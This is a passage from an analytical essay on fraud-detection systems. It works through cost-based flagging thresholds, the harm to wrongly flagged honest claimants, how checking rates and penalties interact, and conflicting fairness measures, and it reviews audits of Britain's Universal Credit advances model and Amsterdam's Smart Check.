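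Accuracy is also a flawed target, because it gives equal weight to a wrongful flag and a missed fraud, whether the fraud was worth £50 or £50,000 and whether the flag delayed the customer by a minute or cost them a month's rent.

Amazon's approach is more careful. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that the company uses to decide which orders to investigate. They compare versions of it by the fraud dollars caught per investigation and the number of investigations, but the rule for a single order also includes a cost for bothering honest customers. Write *v* for the price of the order, *m* for the profit margin, *d* for the share of the price lost in a fraud, *c* for the cost of an investigation and *f* for what they call friction. In their simplified version, Amazon should investigate when the chance of fraud exceeds

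(*c* + *f* + *vm*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

With invented figures of $5 for an investigation, $20 for friction, a 10% margin and a 90% loss, the threshold is 14% for a $500 pair of shoes and 43% for a $50 pair. Butler and colleagues define friction as the fall in the customer's lifetime value to Amazon, or the price of a coupon, so it leaves out the customer's own loss. If a woman doesn't get shoes in time for a funeral on Saturday but keeps shopping at Amazon, the friction is zero by this definition.

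Lenders can also leave the harm to wrongly rejected borrowers out of their calculations. In a credit example in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the cost of a wrong rejection includes only the lender's lost profit, adjusted for the fact that the lender will usually lend to somebody else.

### The cost rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard way to make decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than another. The decision-maker estimates how likely each possibility is and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

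Write *r* for the chance that a claim is false, c_FN for the cost of missing a fraud and c_FP for the cost of flagging an honest claim. Paying without a check costs *r* × c_FN on average, and flagging costs (1 − *r*) × c_FP. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

*r* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed fraud costs the insurer £1,000 and a wrongful flag costs it £25, the threshold is 25/1,025, or about 2.4%. In the worked example 2% of all claims were false, so this insurer would flag claims hardly more suspicious than average. If it also counts £300 of harm to the honest claimant, c_FP becomes £325 and the threshold rises to about 24.5%. This reduces the number of honest people the insurer is willing to flag to stop one fraud from 40 to about three.

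The table shows what each of the three settings for the insurer's model in the first section would cost for 100,000 claims, counting £1,000 for every missed fraud.

| Setting | Frauds missed | Honest claimants flagged | Cost to the insurer | Cost with £300 of harm per wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 2,000 | 0 | £2.00 million | £2.00 million |
| High threshold | 1,000 | 980 | £1.02 million | £1.32 million |
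| Middle threshold | 400 | 4,900 | £0.52 million | £1.99 million |
| Low threshold | 100 | 19,600 | £0.59 million | £6.47 million |

An insurer that counts only its own costs will choose the middle threshold. If it also counts the harm to claimants, the high threshold is clearly best, and the middle one is barely better than paying every claim unread. Paying every claim unread, shown in the first row, looks better than it should, because more people would cheat if nobody checked.

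In 2001, Elkan took account of refusing honest customers, but only as a cost to the bank. In his example, refusing a genuine card payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, and approving a genuine one earns it 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 3.8%, even if the payment is 96% likely to be genuine.

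The ratio between the cost of a missed fraud and the cost of a false alarm is often a guess. *SecureBank* (2025), a test of a fraud model for banks, sets it at 50 and calls that figure an assumption, not an estimate of what banks lose. When the threshold was chosen, the model wrongly flagged 34 honest cases and missed 13 frauds, and the false alarms made up only 5% of the total cost. A ratio of five would have given each false alarm ten times as much weight relative to a missed fraud.

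The rule also needs a true probability, which a suspicion score may not be. Fraud is so rare that developers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of false and honest claims, which makes every claim look riskier than it is. Elkan shows how to correct for this, as long as false and honest claims each resemble those in the training data. Suppose such a model gives the driver with the dented bumper a 71% chance of lying. Multiplying those odds, 71 to 29, by the real odds of fraud across all claims, 2 to 98, gives a corrected chance of about 4.8%. An insurer that counts only its own costs would still flag her, while one that counts £300 of harm would pay her claim.

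### Who could set the figure

The £300 is invented, and it changes the threshold tenfold. An insurer has an obvious reason to choose a low figure.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, already awards compensation for similar harm. Its *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience* gives the usual amounts. The last column below puts the top of each award range into the cost rule, along with the insurer's own £25 and a £1,000 fraud.

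| Effect of the firm's mistake | Usual award | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small error or short delay | An apology or under £100 | 11% |
| Some distress, for days or weeks | £100–£300 | 24.5% |
| Considerable distress, for weeks or months | Over £300, up to £750 | 44% |
| Substantial distress, perhaps humiliation | Over £750, up to £1,500 | 60% |
| Sustained distress and severe disruption, typically for over a year | Over £1,500, up to £5,000 | 83% |

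Several Financial Ombudsman Service cases concern insurers that recorded customers as fraudsters. One decision, *DRN 3332271*, closely resembles the driver's case. An insurer had put a fraud marker on a couple's record because of photo metadata alone, and the couple said a lender had then turned them down for a mortgage. In 2022 an ombudsman provisionally found that this evidence alone was not enough, and proposed removing the marker and paying them £300. In another case, the Service had the marker removed and awarded £150. In *DRN 4679377*, it considered £1,500 fair for a customer who had worried about a serious allegation for a long time.

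These awards are a better starting point than an insurer's guess, but they compensate for a mistake by the firm. An insurer that politely questions an honest driver on good grounds has made no mistake and would probably owe her nothing. The awards also go only to people who complain. So £300 is about right for a wrongful accusation but too high for a phone call.

For public benefits, an agency could ask people how much the harm matters to them. It would have to ask claimants in particular, because Dong and colleagues found that other people misjudge what claimants want. In their British survey, trust in the government also fell more consistently with extra wrongful rejections than it rose with extra speed, among both claimants and non-claimants.

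A third option is to make the firm compensate people it wrongly flags. If an insurer owed £300 to everyone it flagged and then cleared, the harm would appear in its accounts, giving it a financial reason to avoid flagging honest customers. But it would also save £300 each time it failed to clear someone, so the payment would work only if an outsider could review the cases it left unresolved.

### How much checking is enough

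The cost rule treats the amount of fraud as fixed, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let it depend on how much the firm checks. In the simplest version of their model, some applicants are honest and deserve to be accepted, and the rest can get through only by faking something. Applicants know how much the firm checks before they decide what to do.

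Acceptance is worth u+ to an applicant, and refusal is worth nothing. Faking lowers the applicant's payoff by c_G. An applicant caught faking loses the acceptance and may also be penalized, and Δ is the total difference in value between being accepted and being caught. The firm catches a faker with probability *p*, the checking rate. The same checks wrongly flag an honest applicant with probability α*p*, where α is below 1, and the firm treats that applicant exactly like a faker.

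A faker can expect u+ − *p*Δ − c_G. Faking stops being worthwhile when this reaches zero, which happens at the checking rate

p_g = (u+ − c_G) / Δ.

An honest applicant pays nothing to fake and can expect u+ − α*p*Δ. She stops applying when the checking rate passes

p_q = u+ / (αΔ).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are honest. If u+ is 1, c_G is 0.4, Δ is 2 and α is 0.1, then p_g is 0.6/2 = 0.3, so a faker who faces a 30% chance of being caught gives up.

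| Checking rate | Fakers accepted | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 18 | 90.2% |
| 30% | 0 | 27 | 97.3% |
| 60% | 0 | 54 | 94.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 90 | 91.0% |

At a check rate of 30%, the firm wrongly flags 2.7% of all applicants. Doubling the checks would raise that to 5.4% without deterring anyone else, because above p_g nobody is left to deter and every additional check falls on honest people.

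A firm that aims at finds per investigation would count the row with the best result as a failure. Nobody fakes at that checking rate, so all 27 people the system flags are honest and its precision is zero. A manager who saw a year of checks with no finds would be tempted to cut them, and the fakers would return if he did. The agency in the town made that mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti avoid it by assuming that the firm commits to a checking rate and keeps to it.

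In this example p_q is 1/0.2 = 5. No firm can check more than 100% of applicants, so the honest always apply. With a harsher penalty, such as a Δ of 20, all the honest applicants would leave once the checking rate passed 50%. Good alternatives elsewhere would also draw some of them away. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's simulations, honest people's alternatives vary in quality and the penalty is fairly harsh. Its settings imply that about 12% of honest people already stay away at the checking rate that deters the last faker.

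Checks do not always improve accuracy. Without them, the firm in the example accepts everyone and is right 90% of the time. With α at 0.4, checks at 30% would wrongly flag 108 of the 900 honest applicants, and accuracy would fall to 89.2%. If α is above about 0.37, a firm that cares only about accuracy should check nobody.

The insurer in the worked example is far below that point. It catches 80% of false claims and flags 5% of honest ones, so its α is about 0.06. But α rises from 0.02 at the high threshold to 0.21 at the low one, because each step down adds less suspicious claims. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti hold α constant in this version, so they probably understate how much the last checks harm honest people in a system with a threshold.

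Fakers also differ in how much they lose when the firm catches them. Suppose these losses are spread evenly from one to five, and checking everyone would cost twice what deterring every faker is worth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula then gives a best checking rate of about 27%, which deters 70% of the fakers. Deterring them all would take a rate of 60% and cost more than it gained. So a firm may be checking enough even if some fraud remains. The fakers it fails to deter are those with the least to lose, who in practice would often be professionals with disposable accounts.

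### Rare checks and harsh penalties

Would-be fakers respond only to the expected loss *p*Δ, the probability of a loss times its size. A 30% chance of losing 2 deters them as well as a 3% chance of losing 20, but firms and the public have reason to care which one is used.

The firm pays for each check and loses an honest applicant with each wrongful flag, so checking less often reduces both costs. Penalties cost the firm nothing because other people pay them. The firm should therefore make the penalty as large as the law allows and check as little as it can. Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime has the same implication.

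A planner counts everyone's losses, including those of the few honest people the penalty hits. In the next table, the harm to a wrongly flagged person is Δ²/2, the loss from checking is 0.09 times the checking rate, and the law limits Δ to 20. The table shows scores, where 1 would mean that every decision was right and caused no loss.

| | Planner's choice | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty gap (Δ) | 2 | 20 |
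| Checking rate | 30% | 3% |
| Honest people wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 27 | about 3 |
| Result for the firm | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Result after harm to the wrongly flagged | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The firm's choice flags fewer honest people but penalizes each of them more harshly. Whether that is worse depends on how harm grows with the penalty. An honest applicant's expected loss, α*p*Δ, is 0.06 in both columns. If a penalty ten times as large did exactly ten times the harm, the planner would prefer the firm's choice, because rare checks are cheaper. The planner prefers milder penalties only because Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that harm grows faster than the penalty. This seems right when people lose their homes or bank accounts, since someone with few savings can absorb ten small losses more easily than one large one.

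When faking gets cheaper, the planner has reason to check more but not to punish more. If image generators cut the cost of faking a dented bumper from 0.4 to 0.1, the planner would keep the punishment Δ at 2 and raise the checking rate from 30% to 45%. The share of applicants who are honest but get flagged would rise from 2.7% to about 4%.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also has an example in which larger penalties replace checks, whether the aim is the public's welfare or the interest of the principal, the party doing the checking. This is consistent with Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, who study what the penalty should be, because the example takes the size of the penalty as given and deals with how much to check.

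A firm that ignores the harm of false accusations may check too little when it sets the penalties itself and too much when others set them. In a simulation with 12,000 people, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti held the penalty and the other terms fixed and found that the firm did best with a checking rate of about 80%, while the public did best with one of about 75%. British insurers partly control the penalties. They can refuse a claim, cancel a policy and report a customer to Cifas, a database of suspected fraud that other firms use, but an ombudsman can reverse all of these decisions.

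One insurer's response was near the harsh end of the range. In a case that went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the insurer suspected fraud in an extra claim, cancelled the policy and asserted a right to recover about £15,000 it had already paid. The Service's investigator agreed that the insurer could decline the extra claim, but found too little evidence of fraud. She said the insurer should reinstate the policy and not try to recover the £15,000.

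### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that applicants know the checking rate and respond to it rationally. Few insurance customers could name their insurer's rate within a factor of ten. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for people who underestimate the rate, and show that the firm then gets less deterrence from the same checks. The survey of American taxpayers suggests that people may underestimate the rate even after being checked themselves. A firm could fix this by publishing its rate. But honest people do not always respond rationally, since some react to a wrongful check by leaving or perhaps by cheating.

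In the model, the firm meets each customer only once, so nobody holds a grudge or builds up a good record. The model also has no appeals. If half of the wrongly flagged could clear themselves quickly and the fakers could not, this would effectively halve α, and 13 or 14 people in the example would suffer the penalty instead of 27. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti leave appeals for later work. All their results come from proofs and invented populations, so p_g is useful for thinking about checks, but an insurer could not look up its value.

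### Caps on false flags

A regulator could limit the false positive rate instead of putting a price on the harm. A cap is simple to state, and a firm can't avoid it by claiming that honest people don't mind being suspected.

The main weakness of a cap is that it still puts a price on sparing an honest person, but hides it. In the worked example, a cap of 1% would force the insurer from the middle threshold to the high one, sparing 3,920 honest claimants and letting through another 600 frauds, worth £600,000. That is £153 of fraud for each person spared, which is worthwhile if a wrongful flag does £300 of harm but not if it does £50. A cap also takes no account of whether a missed fraud is worth £100 or £10,000.

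*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) tests a system whose threshold was set to flag at most 0.15% of genuine transactions. It flagged 0.167%, or 190 genuine payments instead of about 171. Of all the payments it flagged, 86% were fraudulent, but it caught only 28% of the fraud. A firm could accept those figures for small card payments, but they would be harder to defend to people who lost their savings to fraud the system missed.

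A system that meets its targets in testing often misses them later. Pande and Zeng (2026), who work for the identity-verification company Socure, studied this using synthetic data in *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*. They tested sets of fraud rules that had to reach a minimum precision or catch a minimum share of fraud. When they chose the best-looking set on 1,500 cases, it missed its target on new data about 21% of the time, although fraud had not changed. With 150,000 cases, it missed 4.5% of the time. Requiring a statistical safety margin removed these failures, but with 1,500 cases they then found an acceptable set only 61% of the time. When the fraud signals weakened after testing, some sets with the margin also failed.

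Pande and Zeng also tested a 5% cap on false positives, using a public synthetic dataset of fraudulent bank account applications. Their rules flagged less than 0.02% of the honest applicants but caught less than 1% of the fraud, which shows that a system can meet a cap and still be nearly useless.

A cap per person would limit how many false flags the same person receives, which a low average false positive rate does not. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 people received about ten false flags each in a year, although the average false positive rate was only 1%. If the firm could flag each person no more than once a year, those 500 false flags would fall to about 50.

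If a firm capped flags at one per customer per year, a dishonest customer flagged and cleared in January could cheat freely until December. Some taxpayers may already reason this way after a check. The firm could reduce this risk by requiring stronger grounds to flag a cleared customer again, instead of exempting her, and by ignoring the cap when it has new evidence of what she did. A cap across several firms would be harder to run, because they would have to share a list of people they had suspected, which could easily become a blacklist. Nobody seems to have published a test of a cap per person.

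### Conduct only, and mistakes apart from fraud

A ban on signals other than conduct would address the complaint that people have to account for their neighbours, but the system would detect less fraud. In the earlier example, the old photo or the bad district alone raised the chance of a false claim to 17%. If the two signals are independent, a claim with both has a 67% chance of being false.

The ban would also be hard to enforce, since what people do reflects where they live and what they earn. Amsterdam left nationality and similar inputs out of a model for welfare applications and still found bias in which applications the model flagged. Cheats can fake their conduct more easily than their address, so a system that uses only conduct may be easier to fool.

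Ebrahimi and Franceschetti partly answer that last objection. In their main example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsely report assets at a cost of 0.2. If the lender catches 5% of false reports and Δ is 2, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, lying costs 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.0, so she earns the credential. Without checks, the lender would have to give reported assets less weight or ignore them, which would hurt honest applicants who have assets. Similarly, an insurer could keep using photos and invoices, which are evidence about the claim, by checking a few of them well. It would then need to rely less on the claimant's district.

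Separating mistakes from fraud would change the penalties more than the signals the system uses. A system could look for wrong payments and prompt a correction, and nobody would be accused unless somebody found evidence of intent. The insurer that wanted £15,000 back would have lost little if it had only declined the extra claim. Benefit agencies have more to gain from this approach, because so many of the overpayments they find are mistakes.

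Cheats will say they made a mistake if that lets them avoid a penalty. If half of the fakers in the first example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model got away with this and lost only the acceptance, the average Δ would fall from 2 to 1.5, p_g would rise from 30% to 40%, and the firm would wrongly flag 36 honest applicants in every 1,000 instead of 27. But many of the 36 would get a correction instead of a penalty, which seems a good exchange for most people. It depends, though, on staff treating mistakes as mistakes, and the Swedish two-day rule shows how easily an agency can relabel a mistake as fraud.

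### Responses that match the evidence

With a single threshold, the insurer has to treat a 25% suspicion and a 90% suspicion alike. The insurer could instead choose among several responses and apply the cost rule to each step up. The figures below are invented, and the second column includes the insurer's own costs.

| Response | Total cost if the claimant is honest | Fraud prevented if she is not | Use it when the chance of fraud exceeds |
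|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the original photo | £15 | £500 | 3% |
| Interview her and visit the garage | £150 | £800 | 31% |
| Refuse the claim and report her | £1,650 | £1,000 | 88% |

Each threshold comes from comparing a response with the next, more severe one. An interview costs an honest claimant £135 more than a question and prevents £300 more fraud, so it is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 135/435, or 31%. The driver whose photo predates her policy has a 17% probability of fraud, so she would get a question about the photo. If the insurer also counted her district, the probability would be 67% and she would get an interview. Dropping the district therefore costs the insurer less than it seemed to, because the insurer would still ask her about the photo.

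In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service already expects insurers to have strong evidence before accusing a customer of fraud, because the consequences are so serious (*DRN 4289829*). Insurers also vary the severity of their responses, though not always by how sure they are. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5877197*, Admiral said that it no longer reports claims like the customer's to Cifas if they are worth less than a set amount. An investigator had recommended that Admiral pay her £650 for wrongly concluding that she had committed fraud, and Admiral disagreed. Sparing people with small claims is sensible, since the harm of a Cifas marker does not shrink with the claim, but it does not protect honest people with large claims.

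Even at 88%, the insurer would wrongly refuse up to 12 honest people in every 100. Anyone who sides with the spectator at the rodeo will say that no score is high enough to justify a refusal by itself. The insurer can meet this objection by using the score only to decide whether to ask questions and investigate, and by refusing only on evidence about the claim itself.

Mild responses are easy to overuse because each one costs little. With a threshold of 3% for a question, the insurer might write to a fifth of its honest claimants, which could be worthwhile if the letter costs each of them £15. But some honest people may never reply, like many Americans who get such letters from the tax authority, and so lose money they are entitled to. For them the letter costs the whole payment, so it belongs much lower in the table. An insurer could keep the question mild by phoning people who don't reply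 before it treats their silence as an answer.

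## Testing a system that suspects people

An insurer's ordinary records don't show whether customers who didn't answer its letter were hiding something or never opened it. The insurer can find out by phoning them. Testing a whole system also takes extra work to gather information that ordinary records lack.

### What an audit needs

The table lists the records an auditor would want from the driver's insurer, or from a benefit agency.

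| Record | What it lets an auditor measure |
|---|---|
| Outcomes of flagged cases | Precision |
| Outcomes of a random control sample that includes unflagged cases | The base rate, the false positive rate and the share of fraud the system misses |
| Reviewers' decisions, including some they made without seeing a score | Whether reviewers correct the software or follow it |
| Dates of each flag, request and payment | How long honest people wait, including the unluckiest |
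| Appeals and their results | Wrongful refusals, among those who appealed |
| Flags per person over several years | Whether the same honest people keep coming under suspicion |
| Age, sex, origin and similar characteristics | Whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups |

Insurers collect the first of these anyway. The random sample is more expensive, and a small one gives only a rough estimate of how much fraud the model catches. In the worked example, 400 of the 93,500 unflagged claims were false. If the insurer checked 1,000 of them at random, it would expect to find about four false claims, and usually between one and eight. The model caught 80% of all fraud, but the insurer would estimate 94% if it found one false claim and 68% if it found eight.

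Comparing groups requires even larger samples. If one customer in ten belongs to a minority, about 100 of the 1,000 sampled claims will be theirs, and the insurer will probably find no false claims among them. It will then know almost nothing about how much fraud the model misses in that group.

A low number of successful appeals may mean that an insurer seldom errs, or that people it wrongly refused gave up. An auditor can tell which is true only by contacting some of the people who were refused and never appealed.

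### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect records, two auditors can disagree about whether a system is fair, because they measure different things. Suppose an insurer covers two towns, Ashby and Barton, and receives 10,000 claims from each. In Ashby 4% of claims are dishonest, and in Barton 1% are. In both towns, the insurer's model catches 80% of the dishonest claims and flags 5% of the honest ones.

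| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest claims flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Honest claims flagged | 480 | 495 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| Precision | 40% | 14% |

An honest claimant has the same 5% chance of being flagged in either town, so the system is fair by that measure. If fairness means flagging the same share of claims in each town, the system is unfair to Ashby, where it flags a larger share. It is unfair to Barton if flags should be equally reliable in both towns, because six in seven of Barton's flags are mistakes.

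The insurer cannot fix this with a better model unless that model makes no mistakes. Write *q* for precision. Rearranging the formula in the first section gives the false positive rate:

*f* = *c* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If two groups have different base rates *b*, and the insurer requires the same precision and the same share of fraud caught in both, their false positive rates have to differ. For Barton to reach Ashby's 40% precision while the model still caught 80% of the fraud there, Barton's false positive rate would have to fall to 1.2%. Honest people in Ashby would then be four times as likely to be suspected as honest people in Barton. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper on predicting reoffending.

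The conflict between fairness measures disappears if the groups are equally honest, so the treatment of women in the Swedish benefit model was hard to defend by any of them. The conflict is worst where the difference in base rates is doubtful. An agency that has checked Ashby more heavily for years will have found more wrong claims there, and it may have caused some of them if people retaliate when wrongly checked.

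The false positive rate seems the best measure to put first when testing a system that suspects people, because it shows how often the system flags those who have done nothing wrong. It is also the measure that firms and agencies are least able to report, because they can't calculate it without knowing how many people in each group are honest.

### Britain's test of its own model

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the software that screens these requests. DWP trained the software, a machine-learning model, on the outcomes of past requests. The model estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent and sends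 the riskiest ones to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them.

The department had good reason to act. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, its most senior official, Schofield (2025), recalled that it had received about 100,000 fraudulent requests over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The department estimated fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 at between nothing and £60 million. It can't be more exact because, as Schofield admits, it has no programme of random enquiries to measure how many requests are fraudulent.

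The model has contributed little to the fall. Schofield writes that in three years it led staff to refuse about 7,000 requests and directly saved less than £5.0 million, or around £700 per refusal. He credits the rest of the fall to the department's controls as a whole.

The department's main evidence for the model is that it is 2.9 times as effective as random selection, meaning that staff refused 2.9 times as large a share of the requests it flagged as of those in a control sample. The sample combines random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that the department drew the same fraction of each kind. If so, the sample is representative of all requests, and 2.9 is a respectable result. The sample could not have been half high-risk and half low-risk, because its refusal rate would then be at least half that of the flagged requests, and the ratio could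 not exceed two.

The figure doesn't show how often a flag is right, and the department publishes ratios but not precision. When an MP asked whether it collected data on false positives, the minister referred to the assessment (Western 2025, *Social Security Benefits*). Other published figures allow a rough estimate of precision. The model scores about a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the British privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. The table assumes a million requests a year, 2,300 refusals a year and a ratio of 2.9, and varies the share of requests that are fraudulent. The top row uses the department's upper estimate, £60 million out of £0.8 billion.

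| Fraudulent requests | Precision | Flags a year | Honest requests flagged | Share of fraud the model stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 22% | 10,700 | 8,400 | 3% |
| 2% | 6% | 40,000 | 38,000 | 12% |
| 1% | 3% | 80,000 | 78,000 | 23% |

Even in the top row, nearly four in five flagged requests are honest. Where there is less fraud, the model stops a larger share of it but also flags many more honest requests. Nobody outside the department knows which row is closest to the truth, but the department could settle this by publishing a single number.

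The review is better designed than most. Staff get a mixture of high-risk and control cases, and the department doesn't tell them the score or whether the model sent the case. A reviewer who thinks a case may be there by chance has less reason to search the file until something turns up. This also makes the refusals better labels than the verdicts of investigators who have seen a score of 90. But a claimant refused because she couldn't prove her address in time still gets the same label as an impostor.

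#### Which groups came under suspicion

The department compared how often the model flagged each group and how often staff then refused the request. The last column below multiplies the two to show how many refusals followed from flags on each group, relative to its number of requests. Each age group is compared with people aged 35 to 44.

| Group | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Refused after a flag, per request |
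|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK / UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples / single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported / did not report an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and those flags were much less reliable. It flagged people aged 66 or older 49 times as often, but they made up only 0.1% of cases because most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as it should for claimants over 45, and promised to retrain it.

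The results for non-UK nationals show how fairness measures can conflict in a real system. Flags on them were as reliable as flags on British claimants, so the model passes a test of equal precision. But it flagged them 2.27 times as often, including honest people, much as the Swedish model did with people of foreign background. The department treated the mismatch as a fault that retraining should reduce, and did not use the equal precision as a defence.

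The department's verdict on couples is harder to follow. It judged a result good if both ratios were above one or both were below one, and for couples both were below one. But a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal as a flag on a single person. Staff refused a fifth as many couples' requests after a flag, while honest couples came under suspicion more than 80% as often as honest single people. Couples therefore passed the test even though the model's flags on them were especially unreliable.

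The department tested only one of the characteristics that British equality law protects, which was age. Claimants can answer questions about others, such as ethnicity and disability, but the department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of those the model flagged had done so. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The 70% rule is a sensible protection against misleading statistics, but it also means that a characteristic goes untested when too few people answer. The auditors of the Dutch student grant dealt with the same lack of data by using national statistics on groups of students, and the department could try something similar with census data.

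The assessment reports that requests the model flagged and staff approved took a median of one day to pay, while the median for other requests was payment on the same day. That wait is short, and no longer than the delay from the department's other fraud controls. But some people could have waited much longer, because the median would still be one day if one approved claimant in ten waited two weeks for money to buy food.

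#### Whether the model is worth having

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The department did not say whether the model has saved more than it cost. Based on the model's 2.9 ratio, if staff had reviewed the same number of requests chosen at random, they would have refused about 800 a year instead of 2,300, and the department would have lost up to £1.1 million more annually, about 0.14% of what it pays out in advances. This estimate leaves out savings from deterrence, which could be larger, though fraudsters who don't know how the model works may not fear it more than random checks.

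The department can argue that its controls as a whole burden honest people less than the earlier system did, but this does not show that the model in particular is worth using. DWP's entry in the government's public register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, says that every claimant once had to attend an appointment before getting an advance. A million appointments would burden honest people far more than 10,000 or even 80,000 reviews.

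It took years for this much to become public. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported the results of an earlier internal test, from February 2024, which the Public Law Project had obtained through a freedom of information request. That test had already found disparities by age and nationality, and the department had seen "no immediate concerns". The register entry appeared in December 2025 with 17 fields withheld, by Trendall's count, on the grounds that the details could help criminals.

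In July 2026 the department sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the Public Accounts Committee published in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The figures above describe the model before the promised retraining.

In August the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain closed an inquiry into whether the model disadvantages them. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the department showed the watchdog's staff classified material, which satisfied them that nationality is not an input. That alone is weak reassurance, because the Dutch student formula did not use origin either. The watchdog also said that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. It may have seen evidence for this, since the published ratio of 2.27 combines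 EU citizens with all other foreigners, but outsiders cannot check.

In November IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department is testing another model, to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff would still make every decision. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims that staff examined in these targeted reviews in 2024–25 were incorrect, against the 24% the department had expected. The department's random checks found overpayments in 21% of claims a year later. The two figures come from different kinds of review, and the random checks may be more thorough, but the department's targeting apparently found errors about as often as random selection would have. The new model therefore has a low standard to beat, and the department has no excuse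 for not publishing the comparison.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build fair software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers were making by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the incorrect applications and avoid discriminating. It gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw access to the models and test results, and they published the story in June 2025.

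The model, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and whether she had applied for benefits before. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The city also chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. Developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations, so the labels came from cases staff had already found suspicious.

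In the city's test, the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that past cases in which applicants with a non-Western background had made errors counted for less when the model learned.

To see how the usual version of this method works, suppose the city has 1,000 past investigations, 400 of migrants and 600 of other people, and staff found errors in 240 cases in each group. That is 60% for migrants and 40% for the others, against 48% overall. To bring both groups to 48%, the developers count each migrant's case with an error as 0.8 of a case and each without one as 1.3. For the others, the weights are 1.2 and about 0.87. The weighted data contain 192 errors among 400 migrants and 288 among 600 others, so the model can no longer learn that migrants, or people who resemble them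 in assets or housing, make more errors.

Reweighting assumes that the difference in the old data came from whom staff chose to investigate. If some of the difference was real, reweighting overcorrects, and the investigated cases can't show how much was real. In tests on the old data, though, the reweighted model spread wrongful flags far more evenly.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city tested the model on real applications. The model was biased again, but in the other direction, and now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city had promised fewer and better investigations, but the model sent more people to investigation than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking the applications that deserved it. In November 2023 the city dropped the project and went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate.

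The most likely reason for the reversal is that new applicants differ from the people staff had previously picked out for investigation. A correction that balanced the system on those people would not necessarily balance it on new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because a pilot of a few months produces few wrongful flags in each group. The city discovered the reversal only by running the system on people who were really applying for welfare, some of whom were investigated because of it.

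Amsterdam also compared its model with the caseworkers it was meant to help. Britain's department compared its model with random selection, which shows that the score contains information but not that it does better than an experienced caseworker. Research on human reviewers gives no reason to assume that either the model or the caseworker would be better. In the only full comparison here, Amsterdam's software did not do better than the caseworkers, even though it was carefully designed and the city was willing to spend money on fairness.

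### Why outsiders seldom test commercial systems

Both tests exist because public bodies answer to parliaments, councils and freedom of information laws. An insurer answers mostly to its shareholders and regulator. It can treat its model as a trade secret, and its customers seldom know they have a score. After more than three years, the lawsuit by Black homeowners against State Farm had not publicly established what tools the insurer used.

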